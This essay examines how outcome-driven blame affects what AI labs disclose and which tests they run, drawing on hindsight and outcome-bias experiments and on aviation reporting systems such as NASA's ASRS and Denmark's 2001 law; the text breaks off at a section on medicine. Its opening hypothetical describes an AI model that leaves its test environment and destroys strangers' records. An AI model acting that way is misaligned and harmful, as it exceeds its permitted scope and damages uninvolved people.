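# How outcome-driven blame after AI incidents shapes what labs disclose and attempt

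## What judging by outcome means, and what experiments have found since 1975

Suppose two AI labs run the same safety test. Each gives a new model a long task on a computer network to see whether it follows its instructions when the work gets difficult. The labs take the same precautions, know the same things about their models and accept the same small risk. Lab A's test ends without incident, but Lab B's model gets into a system outside the test and destroys strangers' records. Customers, journalists and regulators call Lab B reckless. They don't criticize Lab A because they never hear about its test.

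Lab B has faced outcome-driven blame, which means holding people or companies at fault for how things turned out, regardless of what they could have known when they acted. The practice has some justification, because people outside a company see the damage but rarely see how careful the company was. But a lab that expects such blame has reasons to protect itself, and some ways of doing so make other people less safe. It may write its records with a future accuser in mind, keep quiet about failures that other labs could learn from, or drop an experiment that could go wrong in public. Psychologists have studied since the 1970s how people judge decisions by their results, and economists have worked out when people should judge them that way.

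### Terms

Outcome-driven blame draws on two biases that are easy to confuse. Hindsight bias is believing, once the result is known, that it was more predictable than it was. For example, someone might insist that Lab B must have seen the damage coming when it was hard to foresee. Outcome bias is rating the same decision as worse because its result was bad. Someone might accept that the risk of damage was 2% and still think less of the decision because the damage occurred. A risk estimate that the lab wrote down before the test can help against hindsight bias, but it may do nothing against outcome bias, since someone with that bias may already accept the estimate.

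An incident here is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted seriously outside its instructions. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. The Lab B event would have been a near miss if an engineer had noticed in time and stopped the model before it left the test. AI agents are models that carry out tasks by themselves with software tools. An uninstructed action is something an agent does that nobody, including an attacker, told it to do. The Lab B event was both an incident and an uninstructed action. If a criminal had tricked the model into destroying the records, it would have been only an incident.

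Labs describe a model's tests and known problems in a system card, which they publish with the model. A system card can inform readers, or it can serve as defensive documentation, in which records are written, worded or omitted to reduce later blame rather than to inform. Other industries have tried to weaken the motive for defensive documentation. Under a just culture, people can report honest mistakes without punishment but are still punished for recklessness and concealment. A safe harbour is a narrower promise that people will not face specified penalties for reporting something or for testing in good faith. Pilots who report their own errors have long had this kind of protection.

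### Blame for the incident and blame for hiding it

The morning after its test, Lab B must also decide whether to tell anyone. If it does, people will blame it for the incident. If it keeps quiet and outsiders find out, they will blame it more, because people also blame companies for hiding or delaying bad news. A public that is harsher on labs in general could therefore get either more disclosure or less, because blame for incidents discourages disclosure while blame for concealment encourages it.

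A little algebra makes the balance clearer. Let *b* be the cost to the lab of blame for the incident, *c* the extra cost of blame for concealment, and *q* the chance that outsiders discover a hidden incident by themselves. Disclosure costs *b*. Silence costs *q*(*b* + *c*) on average. A lab that looks only at these costs will disclose when

*c* > *b*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

If outsiders would discover one in four hidden incidents, a lab is better off disclosing only when the blame for concealment (*c*) is more than three times the blame for the incident itself (*b*). If they would discover three in four, *c* only has to exceed a third of *b*. Anything that increases *b*, including outcome bias, favours silence unless *c* or the chance of discovery (*q*) also rises. Near misses are a hard case because they leave no victims to complain, so *q* is close to zero.

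Real labs also consider their legal duties, the conscience of their staff and the wish to warn others. Still, the calculation shows why not every public attack on a lab after an incident is evidence that openness gets punished. If critics attack a lab for a month of silence, they give the next lab a reason to speak sooner. In these terms, a just culture lowers *b* for honest mistakes and leaves *c* unchanged.

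### The suspected effects and what would show them

Defensive documentation should leave traces in the records. The best evidence would be two accounts of the same event, one for colleagues and one for outsiders, that differ in substance. Failing that, a researcher could look for changes in wording or detail after a lawsuit or scandal, or ask the people who write the records what they leave out and why. Vagueness alone proves little, because labs also withhold information to protect trade secrets, private data and the security of their systems, and some documents are vague because their authors were in a hurry.

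It is hard to tell whether a lab has become less willing to report incidents. If it reports ten one year and five the next, it may have become safer, or it may be disclosing a smaller share of its incidents. Distinguishing the two requires a count that does not depend on the lab's willingness to report, such as one from an audit of its logs or from victims. A rise in reports soon after a rule change promises protection also suggests that incidents had been going unreported, provided nothing else changed that would make incidents more common.

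Avoided experiments leave the least evidence, because a test that nobody ran has no result and often no paperwork. Evidence could come from a written plan that a lab dropped for a stated reason, from former staff, or from a comparison of labs with similar models but different exposure to blame. Many experiments don't happen for lack of money or time. Others are too dangerous to run, and fear of blame does some good if it prevents them. The suspected harm is the loss of tests that were worth their risk and that a lab would have run if it had expected people to judge the decision rather than the result.

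All of this assumes that people judge decisions by their results, even when they have been given better grounds for judging them. Psychologists can test this in a laboratory by keeping the decision the same and changing only the outcome.

### Knowing how it ended

The first experiments studied hindsight. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know about: a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two cases from psychotherapy. Each passage came with four possible endings. One group of students read only the passage. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different ending as the true one, so three of these four groups received a false ending. All the students then estimated how probable each ending had been, given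 the passage.

Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, with 80 to 100 students each time, which gave 24 chances to compare an ending's probability with and without the news that it had happened. In all 24 the news raised the estimate. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points and the largest 23.4. One group's figures for the Gurkha campaign show the pattern:

| Ending | Average estimate without an ending | Average estimate when told this ending was true |
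|---|---|---|
| British victory (the real one) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Students rated an ending as more likely when they believed it had happened, even if it was false, so they cannot simply have been recognising the truth. Those who believed the British had won also gave much more importance to the passage's remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" than did students who had no ending or who believed the Gurkhas had won. Similarly, after an accident, a warning that sat among fifty other messages can look like the only one that mattered.

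In the second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. The instruction hardly helped. Knowing the ending still raised their estimates by 9.2 points, and the difference from the original 10.8 could easily be chance. In the third, 94 students had to guess other students' answers, and those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points too high for students who did not. This result comes closest to public blame, in which outsiders decide what a company must have thought at the time. Fischhoff remarked that when decision makers are second-guessed in this way, their misfortune comes to look like incompetence or folly.

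FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of repeated experiments, lists three attempts to reproduce the 1975 results. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021, using the design of the second experiment with 890 people. The other two attempts failed, and Seda and colleagues, who made one of them in 2025, concluded that the original has low replicability. The figure of 10.8 points therefore deserves little weight. The general effect has additional support, as *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) lists studies that found it in nurses, voters, surgeons reviewing operations and physicians assessing a diagnosis.

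### The same decision with a different result

Hindsight bias distorts people's estimates of the odds. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether people judging a decision would still hold a bad result against it when they knew the exact odds. They distinguished between relevant information held by the decision maker alone, by the judge alone, and by both. If the decision maker knew something that the judge does not, the result may hint at what it was. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey gave their judges everything the decision maker knew and then the result, which therefore had no bearing on how good the decision was.

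In the first of Baron and Hershey's five experiments, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, the gap was 0.70. The students saw both versions of each case, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which must have reduced the gap. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no, but those seven also rated decisions higher when the outcome was good.

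Later experiments ruled out other explanations, such as that the students might have suspected the case was more complicated than described and the physician had known more. Baron and Hershey replaced the operations with bets decided by a fair roulette wheel, in which a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, forty students rated his choice of the gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They also rated the choice of a safe sum higher when the gamble would have failed. Outside experiments, people usually don't learn how the rejected option would have turned out, as Baron and Hershey observe of medicine. The same is true of safety tests, so a lab can mostly avoid being judged by a test's result if it declines to run the test.

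In another experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 29 students to predict the physician's future competence and told them that other staff performed the operations. They excluded the answers of anyone who thought that results should count. Physicians whose patients did badly were still rated lower, but only by 3.4 points on a 100-point scale.

The fifth experiment bears most directly on trust. A fellow student chooses between two decks of cards on behalf of both players, and a red card wins each of them $20. One deck is half red, and nobody knows the mix of the other, the "mystery deck". In one version, the fellow student draws from the mystery deck first and then switches to the ordinary deck. Switching is sensible after a loss but a poor move after a win, because a red card suggests that the mystery deck is rich in red cards. The loser has made a better decision than the winner. Yet of the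 students who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to let that person choose for them again and 1 became less willing. Of those who read about the loser, 3 became more willing and 12 less. About half of each group did not change their minds.

The first experiment had only twenty students, a small sample for a finding that later researchers have cited well over a thousand times. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 people recruited online, and registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. Each person read only one version of the heart case, as people outside the laboratory see only one outcome. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. When the patient himself had decided, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90. These effects are large, about 1.1 and 0.8 standard deviations. People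 rated the two decisions about equally after a success, but they rated the physician's lower than the patient's after a death. If the result carries over from doctors to companies, people would judge a company whose tests put others at risk more harshly after a bad outcome than someone who had risked only himself.

Even after a death, the average rating stayed above zero, so people thought the decision less good but not wrong. Most participants also thought it proper to take the result into account. They averaged above 4 on a scale of 5 when asked whether one should, and only 44 clearly said no, though those 44 showed the bias as well. Baron and Hershey had described people who fail to meet their own standard of ignoring the result, but most of the larger sample did not hold that standard. Some of them may have been right to consider the result, since the scenario did not say that the physician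 knew no more than the reader. Aiyer and colleagues also used only one scenario, and no group rated the decision without being told a result, so their data cannot show whether failure lowers ratings or success raises them.

### Experts and jurors

In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) tested whether outcome affected the judgments of 112 practising anaesthesiologists, a group closer to the people who sit on inquiries than students or online volunteers are. The question mattered to the researchers because the American Society of Anesthesiologists had been studying malpractice claims since 1985 to reduce risk, and that project depended on the opinion of independent reviewers, as Cheney explained at a meeting described in APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*.

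The researchers took 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm, covering eight recognised classes of anaesthetic complication. For each case, they wrote a second version that was identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one became temporary. The reviewers, who did not know the purpose of the study, used their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice to rate the care in each case as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was made permanent and rose by 28 when a permanent injury was made temporary. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

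Every patient in this experiment had been injured, so it tested the effect of an injury's severity on the experts' judgments, not the effect of harm compared with no harm. The shift of about 30 points is too large to justify easily on the grounds that short summaries leave things out and a worse injury may suggest worse care. It also occurred among reviewers with expertise.

A lab that fears a lawsuit may have a jury's judgment in mind. Kamin and Rachlinski based their experiment on the usual American test of negligence, under which a defendant is at fault for omitting a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. In their scenario, a city must decide whether to employ an operator for its drawbridge in winter, who could raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1,000,000,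 so employing one is worth the money if the chance of a flood is above 10% a year.

Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates listened to about half an hour of recorded testimony from a weather expert, an engineer, dock inspectors and others. One group of 25 heard it as a planning hearing before anything had happened, and only 6 of them would have hired the operator. Another group of 26 heard nearly the same words as a trial, after the city had decided against the operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. They were told to use only what the city could have known at the time, but 15 found it liable for negligence, although about three quarters of the first group had made the same choice as the city.

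Another 25 participants heard the trial with a warning from the judge about hindsight and a request to think of all the ways events could have gone differently. Fourteen of them (56%) found the city liable, compared with 58% without the warning. Earlier studies had reduced the bias by making people write down reasons why events might have ended differently, and Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that merely telling jurors to imagine other outcomes is too weak.

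The experiment has limitations. The students decided alone instead of deliberating as a jury would, and they received no instruction on the burden of proof. It also compared a hearing about what to do with a trial about whom to blame, which are different tasks. Probability estimates were higher in hindsight overall, but foresight and hindsight estimates were much the same among students who favoured the operator, and also among those who did not. The students may have chosen a verdict first and then picked a probability above or below 10% to match it. That would make the result look more like outcome bias than hindsight bias, though a defendant would lose the case either way.

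Kamin and Rachlinski concluded that if courts reliably overestimate how foreseeable accidents were, potential defendants will spend more on precautions than the risk justifies. Their experiment did not test this prediction, and none of the experiments in this line of research followed the people being judged to see what they did next.

### When a bad result is fair evidence

Results should sometimes count in judging a decision, as Baron and Hershey acknowledged in 1988. Someone who knows only that a decision ended in disaster, such as a space-shuttle accident (their example), can reasonably suspect that it was a bad one. The suspicion is more reasonable when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators. A lab that keeps its precautions secret therefore cannot fairly object when outsiders judge it by the damage.

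Hershey and Baron returned to the subject in *Judgment by outcomes* (1992), whose subtitle asks when such judgement is justified. They criticised research in the field for failing to establish that judging by results is a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in a reply also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, answered that their criticism rested on a probabilistic version of the fallacy of affirming the consequent. An example of the plain fallacy is to reason that because careless people cause accidents and this person caused an accident, this person was careless. The deduction fails because careful people cause accidents too. The probabilistic version is sound if the probabilities are right, though they can be surprising.

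Take 1,000 labs that run one risky test each. Suppose that 80% of them are careful and cause harm in 2% of tests, while 20% are careless and cause harm in 10%. The 800 careful labs produce 16 harmful tests and the 200 careless ones produce 20. Before anyone knows how a test went, the chance that a given lab is careless is 20%. After a harm it is

20 / (20 + 16) ≈ 56%.

Causing harm nearly triples the probability that a lab is careless. But 16 of the 36 labs that caused harm were careful, so a public that blames all 36 will be wrong about 44% of them. It will also miss 180 of the 200 careless labs, whose tests happened to cause no harm. A harmless test is weak evidence of care, since it lowers the probability of carelessness only from 20% to about 19%. Several tests together can provide much stronger evidence. If a lab causes harm in both of two tests, and chance affects each test independently,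 the probability that it is careless is 86%.

If outsiders can see all of the lab's precautions, they already know whether it was careful. In this example, harm at a careful lab can only be bad luck, so it should not change their judgement of the lab. If they can see only some of the precautions, the weight that the result deserves depends on how much of the lab's conduct is still hidden. Baron and Hershey's students had all the relevant information and still used the result, which is why their ratings were biased. People who read about an AI incident in the news are seldom so well informed. According to *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, judges have never systematically considered when a result is evidence about the quality of a decision, and they handle the question in a "scattershot fashion".

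Economists have a further argument for judging by results, which concerns incentives. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, analysed a principal, such as an employer or an insurer, who depends on the care of an agent but sees only how things turn out. The agent finds care costly and dislikes risk. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström gave a simple version in which the agent is either careful or careless. The payment *s* that best keeps the agent careful, for each result *x*, satisfies

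1 / *u*′(*s*(*x*)) = *λ* + *μ* [1 − *f*ₗ(*x*) / *f*ₕ(*x*)].

*f*ₗ(*x*) is the probability of the result if the agent is careless, *f*ₕ(*x*) is its probability if the agent is careful, and *λ* and *μ* are positive constants. The left side grows with the payment, because an extra dollar matters less to an agent who already has more. The payment therefore depends on the result only through the ratio *f*ₗ(*x*)/*f*ₕ(*x*), and falls as that ratio rises. With the figures for the labs, a harm is five times as likely from a careless lab as from a careful one, so the bracket equals −4 and the agent is penalized heavily. After a test with no harm, the ratio is about 0.92, so the bracket is +0.08 and the agent gets a small bonus.

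In the model, the principal knows the agent was careful, because the contract makes care worthwhile and both sides know it. So although the formula resembles a statistical inference about whether the agent was careless, it penalises a careful agent when the outcome is bad. Without that penalty, the agent would have no reason to take care. Holmström describes the agent as carrying "excess responsibility for the outcome", and treats this as a drawback of not being able to observe the agent's action. If the principal could observe it, a contract that penalised carelessness directly would work better, and nobody would need to be penalised for bad luck.

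The same reasoning shows which facts about a result should count. Under Holmström's informativeness principle, an additional signal is worth using only if it tells the principal more about what the agent did. In his example of burglary insurance, a householder's precautions affect whether a break-in happens but are assumed not to affect how much the burglar takes. The householder should then pay a fixed sum after any break-in, and the insurer should cover the loss whatever its size. Caplan's anaesthesiologists did something close to the opposite when they judged whether care had been acceptable by whether the injury was permanent. The damage from an AI incident may also depend on who happened to be affected, in which case its size is poor evidence about the lab's conduct.

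One assumption that limits what the model can justify is that the agent has agreed to the contract, which must leave it at least as well off as it would be elsewhere. The principal therefore pays the agent for bearing risk. The public offers labs no such compensation, so a lab that faces penalties for bad luck may prefer not to run the test.

The other assumption is that the principal always sees the result. A lab can often hide it, and then the known harms are no longer a fair sample of all harms. Suppose that in the example the careful labs disclose all 16 of their harmful tests and the careless labs only 10 of their 20. Of the 26 labs that disclose, 10 are careless, or 38%, compared with 56% of all labs that caused harm. The ten that stay silent are all careless. On these assumptions, a harm that a lab discloses is weaker evidence of carelessness than a harm in general, and concealment,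 once discovered, is very strong evidence of it. But if blame for disclosed accidents leads careful labs to hide theirs as often as careless labs do, outsiders will no longer be able to infer anything about a lab's care from whether it disclosed.

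## Aviation since 1975: protection from penalties in return for reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport near Washington in cloud. The crew descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that was the minimum height, and the Boeing 727 hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the US, concluded in *Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia, December 1, 1974* (republished in 2022) that the probable cause was the crew's decision to descend. It attributed that decision to unclear air traffic control procedures, which had led pilots and controllers to misunderstand each other.

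Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. The two flights are about as close as real events come to the matched cases that Baron and Hershey gave their students. Fear of blame did not stop the United crew from reporting the mistake through an internal programme for anonymous reports, which the airline had recently set up. According to NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), United warned its other pilots and notified the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. There was no established way to warn other airlines.

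The FAA announced a national reporting programme in the spring of 1975. It soon concluded that the programme would work better if another organisation received the reports, because the FAA can suspend the licence of a pilot who reports a mistake. NASA had aviation researchers and no power to punish anyone. Under an August 1975 agreement, the FAA funds the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and grants the protection from penalties, while NASA runs it. NASA began taking reports in April 1976.

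### How the US system works

Anyone can file a report, on paper or online, though most come from pilots, cabin crew, controllers and mechanics. The reporter's name and contact details go on an identification strip at the top of the form. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days, and one may call the reporter to clear up details. If the report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends a warning without names to whoever can fix it. NASA then returns the date-stamped strip, which is the reporter's only proof of having filed, and keeps no copy. It removes anything else that could identify the people involved and eventually destroys the original report. Analysts are not allowed to hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

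The reporter gets two kinds of protection, which FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. The FAA may not ask NASA for the reports or use them to enforce its rules. And if the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, such as from a controller, it may still record the violation but will not fine the reporter or suspend the licence, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
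- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the person can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when he or she should have become aware of it.

These terms give pilots a different choice from the one Lab B faced after its test. A pilot who meets the conditions loses little more than the time it takes to write a report, because the FAA cannot use it against them. A pilot who stays silent still risks the penalty if the FAA finds out. Filing is therefore the better choice even when the chance of being caught is small, and the FAA does not have to threaten extra punishment for concealment.

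Reports of crimes and accidents get neither protection. NASA passes them on with the reporter's name attached, sending crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accidents to the NTSB and the FAA. In aviation, "accident" broadly means an event in which someone died or was seriously hurt, or the aircraft was badly damaged. So the protection depends partly on the outcome. If two pilots make the same honest error and one crashes, only the pilot who didn't crash can have the penalty waived. This exclusion has a practical reason: investigators examine accidents anyway, so the government doesn't need to promise protection to get the information. But it also means that aviation's best-known example of a just culture leaves room for outcome-driven blame where the damage is worst.

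NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and 2,568 in March 1996. The average in 2025 was 11,000 a month, according to the aviation news service AIN (2025). NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives a total of more than 2.3 million since 1976. In February 2026, a slower month, NASA received 8,846 reports, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts. The alerts often concern small problems. After one in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway.

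Pilots evidently trust the system enough to use it, and the FAA says that nobody has breached its confidentiality under NASA's management. NASA says nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

### Denmark before and after 2001

The American system has offered protection since it opened, so it has no earlier figures for comparison. Denmark does allow a comparison, because its protection went from weak to weaker to strong within about five years. In the 1990s Danish pilots filed reports with no guarantee against prosecution or release to the press. In 1997 the freedom of information law forced the regulator to reveal the contents of some reports. Airlines complained, and the accident investigators stopped giving the regulator supplementary information. By 1998 the regulator was receiving half as many reports as in 1996, according to a presentation by one of its directors (Christensen,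 2007, *Learning from Incidents*).

Danish air traffic controllers responsible for a loss of separation, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, often did not report it because they feared sanctions. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) attributes this account to Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, head of incident investigation at Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control. In 2000 the chairman of the controllers' association explained the problem on prime-time television. Parliament took it up and unanimously changed the law the next year.

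The new law, in force from August 2001, requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports to report. Those who report within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and discipline, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Anyone who fails to report can be fined. Officials who disclose a report commit an offence, and the public gets only statistics and anonymous summaries. An employer may still retrain a controller whose competence is in doubt or take them off duty, but not as a punishment. In the terms used earlier, Parliament lowered *b*, the blame for an honest mistake, and raised *c*, the blame for hiding it.

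Naviair received 980 reports from controllers in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. People who want similar laws often repeat these figures, which come from a guide to just culture by GAIN Working Group E, an international group of aviation safety specialists. According to the same guide, reports of losses of separation about tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50. So the 15 earlier reports were apparently all losses of separation, and most of the other 930 or so described lesser events that controllers had not reported before. Among pilots, who had been filing reports for years, the increase was just over 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an international conference.

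Even the tripling of reports doesn't isolate the effect of protection. Denmark introduced immunity, confidentiality, a legal duty to report and a fine at the same time, and Naviair briefed its controllers at length and hired investigators to answer them. Any of these could have increased reporting.

The drop after 1997 is in some ways better evidence, because the main change then was that outsiders could read the reports. Reporting also fell in the Netherlands. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew taking off from Amsterdam in poor visibility saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway and stopped in time. Prosecutors charged three controllers. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them, and controllers' reports fell by 50%, according to Moxon in *Flight International*. "We are still suffering because of it," said the head of the Dutch air traffic service. Since nobody was hurt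 or punished, the prospect of a trial was apparently enough to discourage reporting. Both cases rest on brief accounts by officials who wanted stronger protection, and neither includes monthly figures that would show whether reports were already falling.

### More reports, more errors?

Naviair's count may have risen from 15 to 980 because controllers reported a larger share of events, not because Danish skies became more dangerous. A lab's incident count may rise for the same reason. Controllers reported 40 to 50 losses of separation in the second year. If the true number was the same in both years, the 15 reports from the first year covered at most 30% to 38% of these events, and controllers had left out at least 62%.

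NASA warns readers of its database about the same problem. It gets several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude, and these could be more than half of all such events or a small fraction. One area may produce more reports than another because its pilots know more about the system. A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. When reports to a programme for charter operators declined during 2025, the foundation that runs it offered several explanations, including the season, better training and fewer people taking part. AIN thought lower participation was more likely, since reports to NASA had stayed high.

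An increase in reporting can mean that more is going wrong, so GAIN Working Group E is too generous in saying that any increase should count as a healthy sign. The mix of reports helps a little in telling whether reporting has improved. Finland's transport agency, Traficom, observes in *Reporting culture* that where reporting works well, most reports concern minor events. Denmark improved by that measure, since losses of separation apparently made up all of controllers' reports before the reform and about 5% afterward.

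A stable total number of reports can also make changes in one category easier to interpret. Danish reports settled at about 3,700 a year. Reports of private pilots entering runways without permission rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell steadily to 9 in 2006, after the regulator had campaigned on the problem and traced much of it to one airport with a complicated layout. People were still reporting at the usual rate overall, so the fall probably reflects fewer such events. The campaign may have caused the earlier rise by reminding pilots to report.

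### Disputes over discipline at US airlines

NASA's system protects pilots from FAA penalties, but an airline can also discipline its staff. American Airlines set up the first Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) in 1994 to address both. Under an ASAP, an employee reports to a committee of three, with one member each from the airline, the union and the FAA. If the committee accepts the report, training or another correction replaces penalties and discipline. By the end of 2008, more than 70 companies had nearly 170 of these programmes between them.

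By then, four of the largest pilot programmes had stopped. Delta's lapsed in 2006, and those of American, Comair and US Airways in late 2008. AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009) explains that each programme needed renewal every two years with the agreement of all three parties, and that airlines and unions could not agree on when an airline might penalize a pilot who had admitted a mistake. Many pilots regarded even extra simulator training as punishment. Airlines and unions also disagreed about whether an airline could discipline someone for a reported event that it had learned of independently. All sides said they wanted the programmes back. Delta restored its programme in January 2009. American did so in March, a move the Flight Safety Foundation praised in *FSF Praises Reinstatement of American Airlines ASAP* (2009).

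Courts were a further threat, because a promise from an employer and a regulator did not bind them. In 2006 a Comair jet tried to take off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, and 49 of the 50 people on board died. In the resulting litigation, a federal judge upheld an order to release Comair's ASAP reports, observing that Congress could have made such reports confidential but had never done so. The Flight Safety Foundation and others, who were campaigning for legal protection, estimated that about 98% of the information from voluntary programmes would disappear if participants faced prosecution and penalties, but the figure looks more like a guess than a measurement.

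The US Department of Transportation's auditors found faults of the opposite kind. In January 2006, an engine killed a mechanic in El Paso, Texas, who was looking for an oil leak while two pilots ran it. The pilots filed a report under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) within 24 hours, and the committee accepted it before the cause was known. The FAA's member of the committee, a former pilot for the pilots' airline, later told the airline about a confidential complaint concerning the case. The pilots received warning letters.

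The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009) recommended excluding accidents, as NASA's system does, and correcting some committees' belief that ASAP was an amnesty. The auditors also found that airlines reported the same problems and proposed the same remedies quarter after quarter. The FAA could not see national trends because the airlines kept the data. Confidentiality rules also prevented the auditors from finding out how many other accidents the committees had accepted. Protection had produced reports, but outsiders could not check whether the reports were improving safety.

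### Companies that report themselves

The FAA has a separate programme for companies, the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program. An airline or aircraft manufacturer that finds it has broken a rule can tell the FAA and correct the problem, and the FAA will forgo a civil penalty if the company meets the programme's conditions. The protection covers only civil penalties. Unlike in NASA's system, the regulator receives the disclosure directly, knows who made it and monitors the repair.

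### Europe's rules and a study of laboratory workers

The European Union adopted Denmark's general approach in a 2003 directive, which required member states to set up mandatory, confidential and non-punitive reporting. The current law, EU Regulation 376/2014, defines an occurrence as any safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or that could do so if not corrected. A near miss therefore counts as much as a crash, and the duty to report does not depend on the outcome. Bjørn and Grønlykke (2025), two students at Lund University, interviewed 13 captains at European airlines and found that they viewed just culture favourably, but concluded that it had yet to achieve its full potential for reporting.

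Biomedical laboratories carry similar risks but have no such rules. *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories* (Vijayan, 2025) compared 15 people who work with infectious agents in laboratories with five who work in aviation. Only two of the 15 said that their organisation encouraged reports. Twelve had a reporting system but used it only for serious events, and one had no system. The laboratory workers feared blame, a reputation for clumsiness or the loss of their jobs, and some disliked the paperwork or the new rules that followed a report. When a vial of HIV samples burst, drops got into the eyes of a worker who was not wearing goggles. A colleague had to talk the worker into reporting it, even though treatment depended on the report.

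The aviation workers described a strong habit of reporting, but they attributed it only partly to lenient treatment. One recalled that in the early 1990s, controllers who had made a serious mistake would say nothing for 30 days, until their employer reused the radar and voice tapes. The controllers called this the "30-day club". Aircraft now send data to the ground continuously, and another participant said that since everything is tracked, "we might as well report it". A third thought colleagues feared the penalty for not reporting more than the consequences of reporting. One participant had worked for an airline where staff invented reports because an auditor would ask why there were none.

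Twenty people from one researcher's network are too few to measure a difference between industries. Vijayan also asked the two groups different questions, so the laboratory workers talked about fear and the aviation workers about how their employers deal with it. The interviews are more useful as a source of explanations, and they suggest that surveillance and legal duties may encourage aviation reporting as much as protection does. Some details may also be inaccurate. One participant said that reporting "simply stopped" after a prosecution in 1989, but Vijayan's reference for this is the Amsterdam case of 1998, in which reports fell by half.

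### How far the comparison with AI goes

People who propose similar systems for AI usually have NASA's reporting system in mind, but it protects individuals, and after an AI incident the public mostly blames the company. A lab's engineers might report more to their managers under something like an airline's Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). The lab's decision to tell outsiders is closer to an airline's decision to disclose a violation. When an airline does that, the FAA waives only its own civil penalties. The airline can still be sued and lose customers, which may be what a lab fears most.

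Aviation also has many similar events. Thousands of crews fly the same approaches in the same types of aircraft, so a chart that confuses one crew is likely to confuse others. Incidents with AI agents may be harder to learn from in this way. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the combination of tools and data behind an incident may never have arisen in testing. But many customers use copies of the same model, so a mistake that one copy makes may recur in others.

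The separation of roles would be easier to copy, given funding and legislation. In the US, the FAA makes and enforces the rules, the NTSB investigates accidents, and NASA collects reports in which people admit mistakes. A pilot writing in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* noted that a 2026 industry proposal for sharing AI failures had no neutral public body in NASA's place. A reader replied that radar shows controllers what aircraft do whether or not the pilot files a report, but the only evidence of what an AI agent did may be in its developer's logs. A waiver of penalties gives a lab little reason to report a near miss if the lab is confident that the authorities would not otherwise find out.

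The American terms would have covered the near miss, in which an engineer stopped the model in time. But if the law treated the destruction of strangers' records as aviation law treats an accident, the terms would not have covered Lab B, even with better monitoring. To let labs report actual harm without fear of penalties, a government would have to promise them more than the FAA promises pilots.

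## Medicine since the 1990s: unreported errors, defensive practice and open disclosure

Unlike a plane crash, a fatal mistake in a hospital can go unnoticed even when nobody tries to hide it. The patients are already ill, so harm from the wrong drug may look like worsening disease. As a result, *q*, the chance that outsiders discover a hidden incident, is often low in medicine. Doctors also face lawsuits from the people they harm, which no regulator can waive. AI labs are in a similar position on both detection and lawsuits. Medicine also has evidence on all three suspected effects of blame: missing reports, defensive work and avoided risks.

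### Nursing units that recorded more errors

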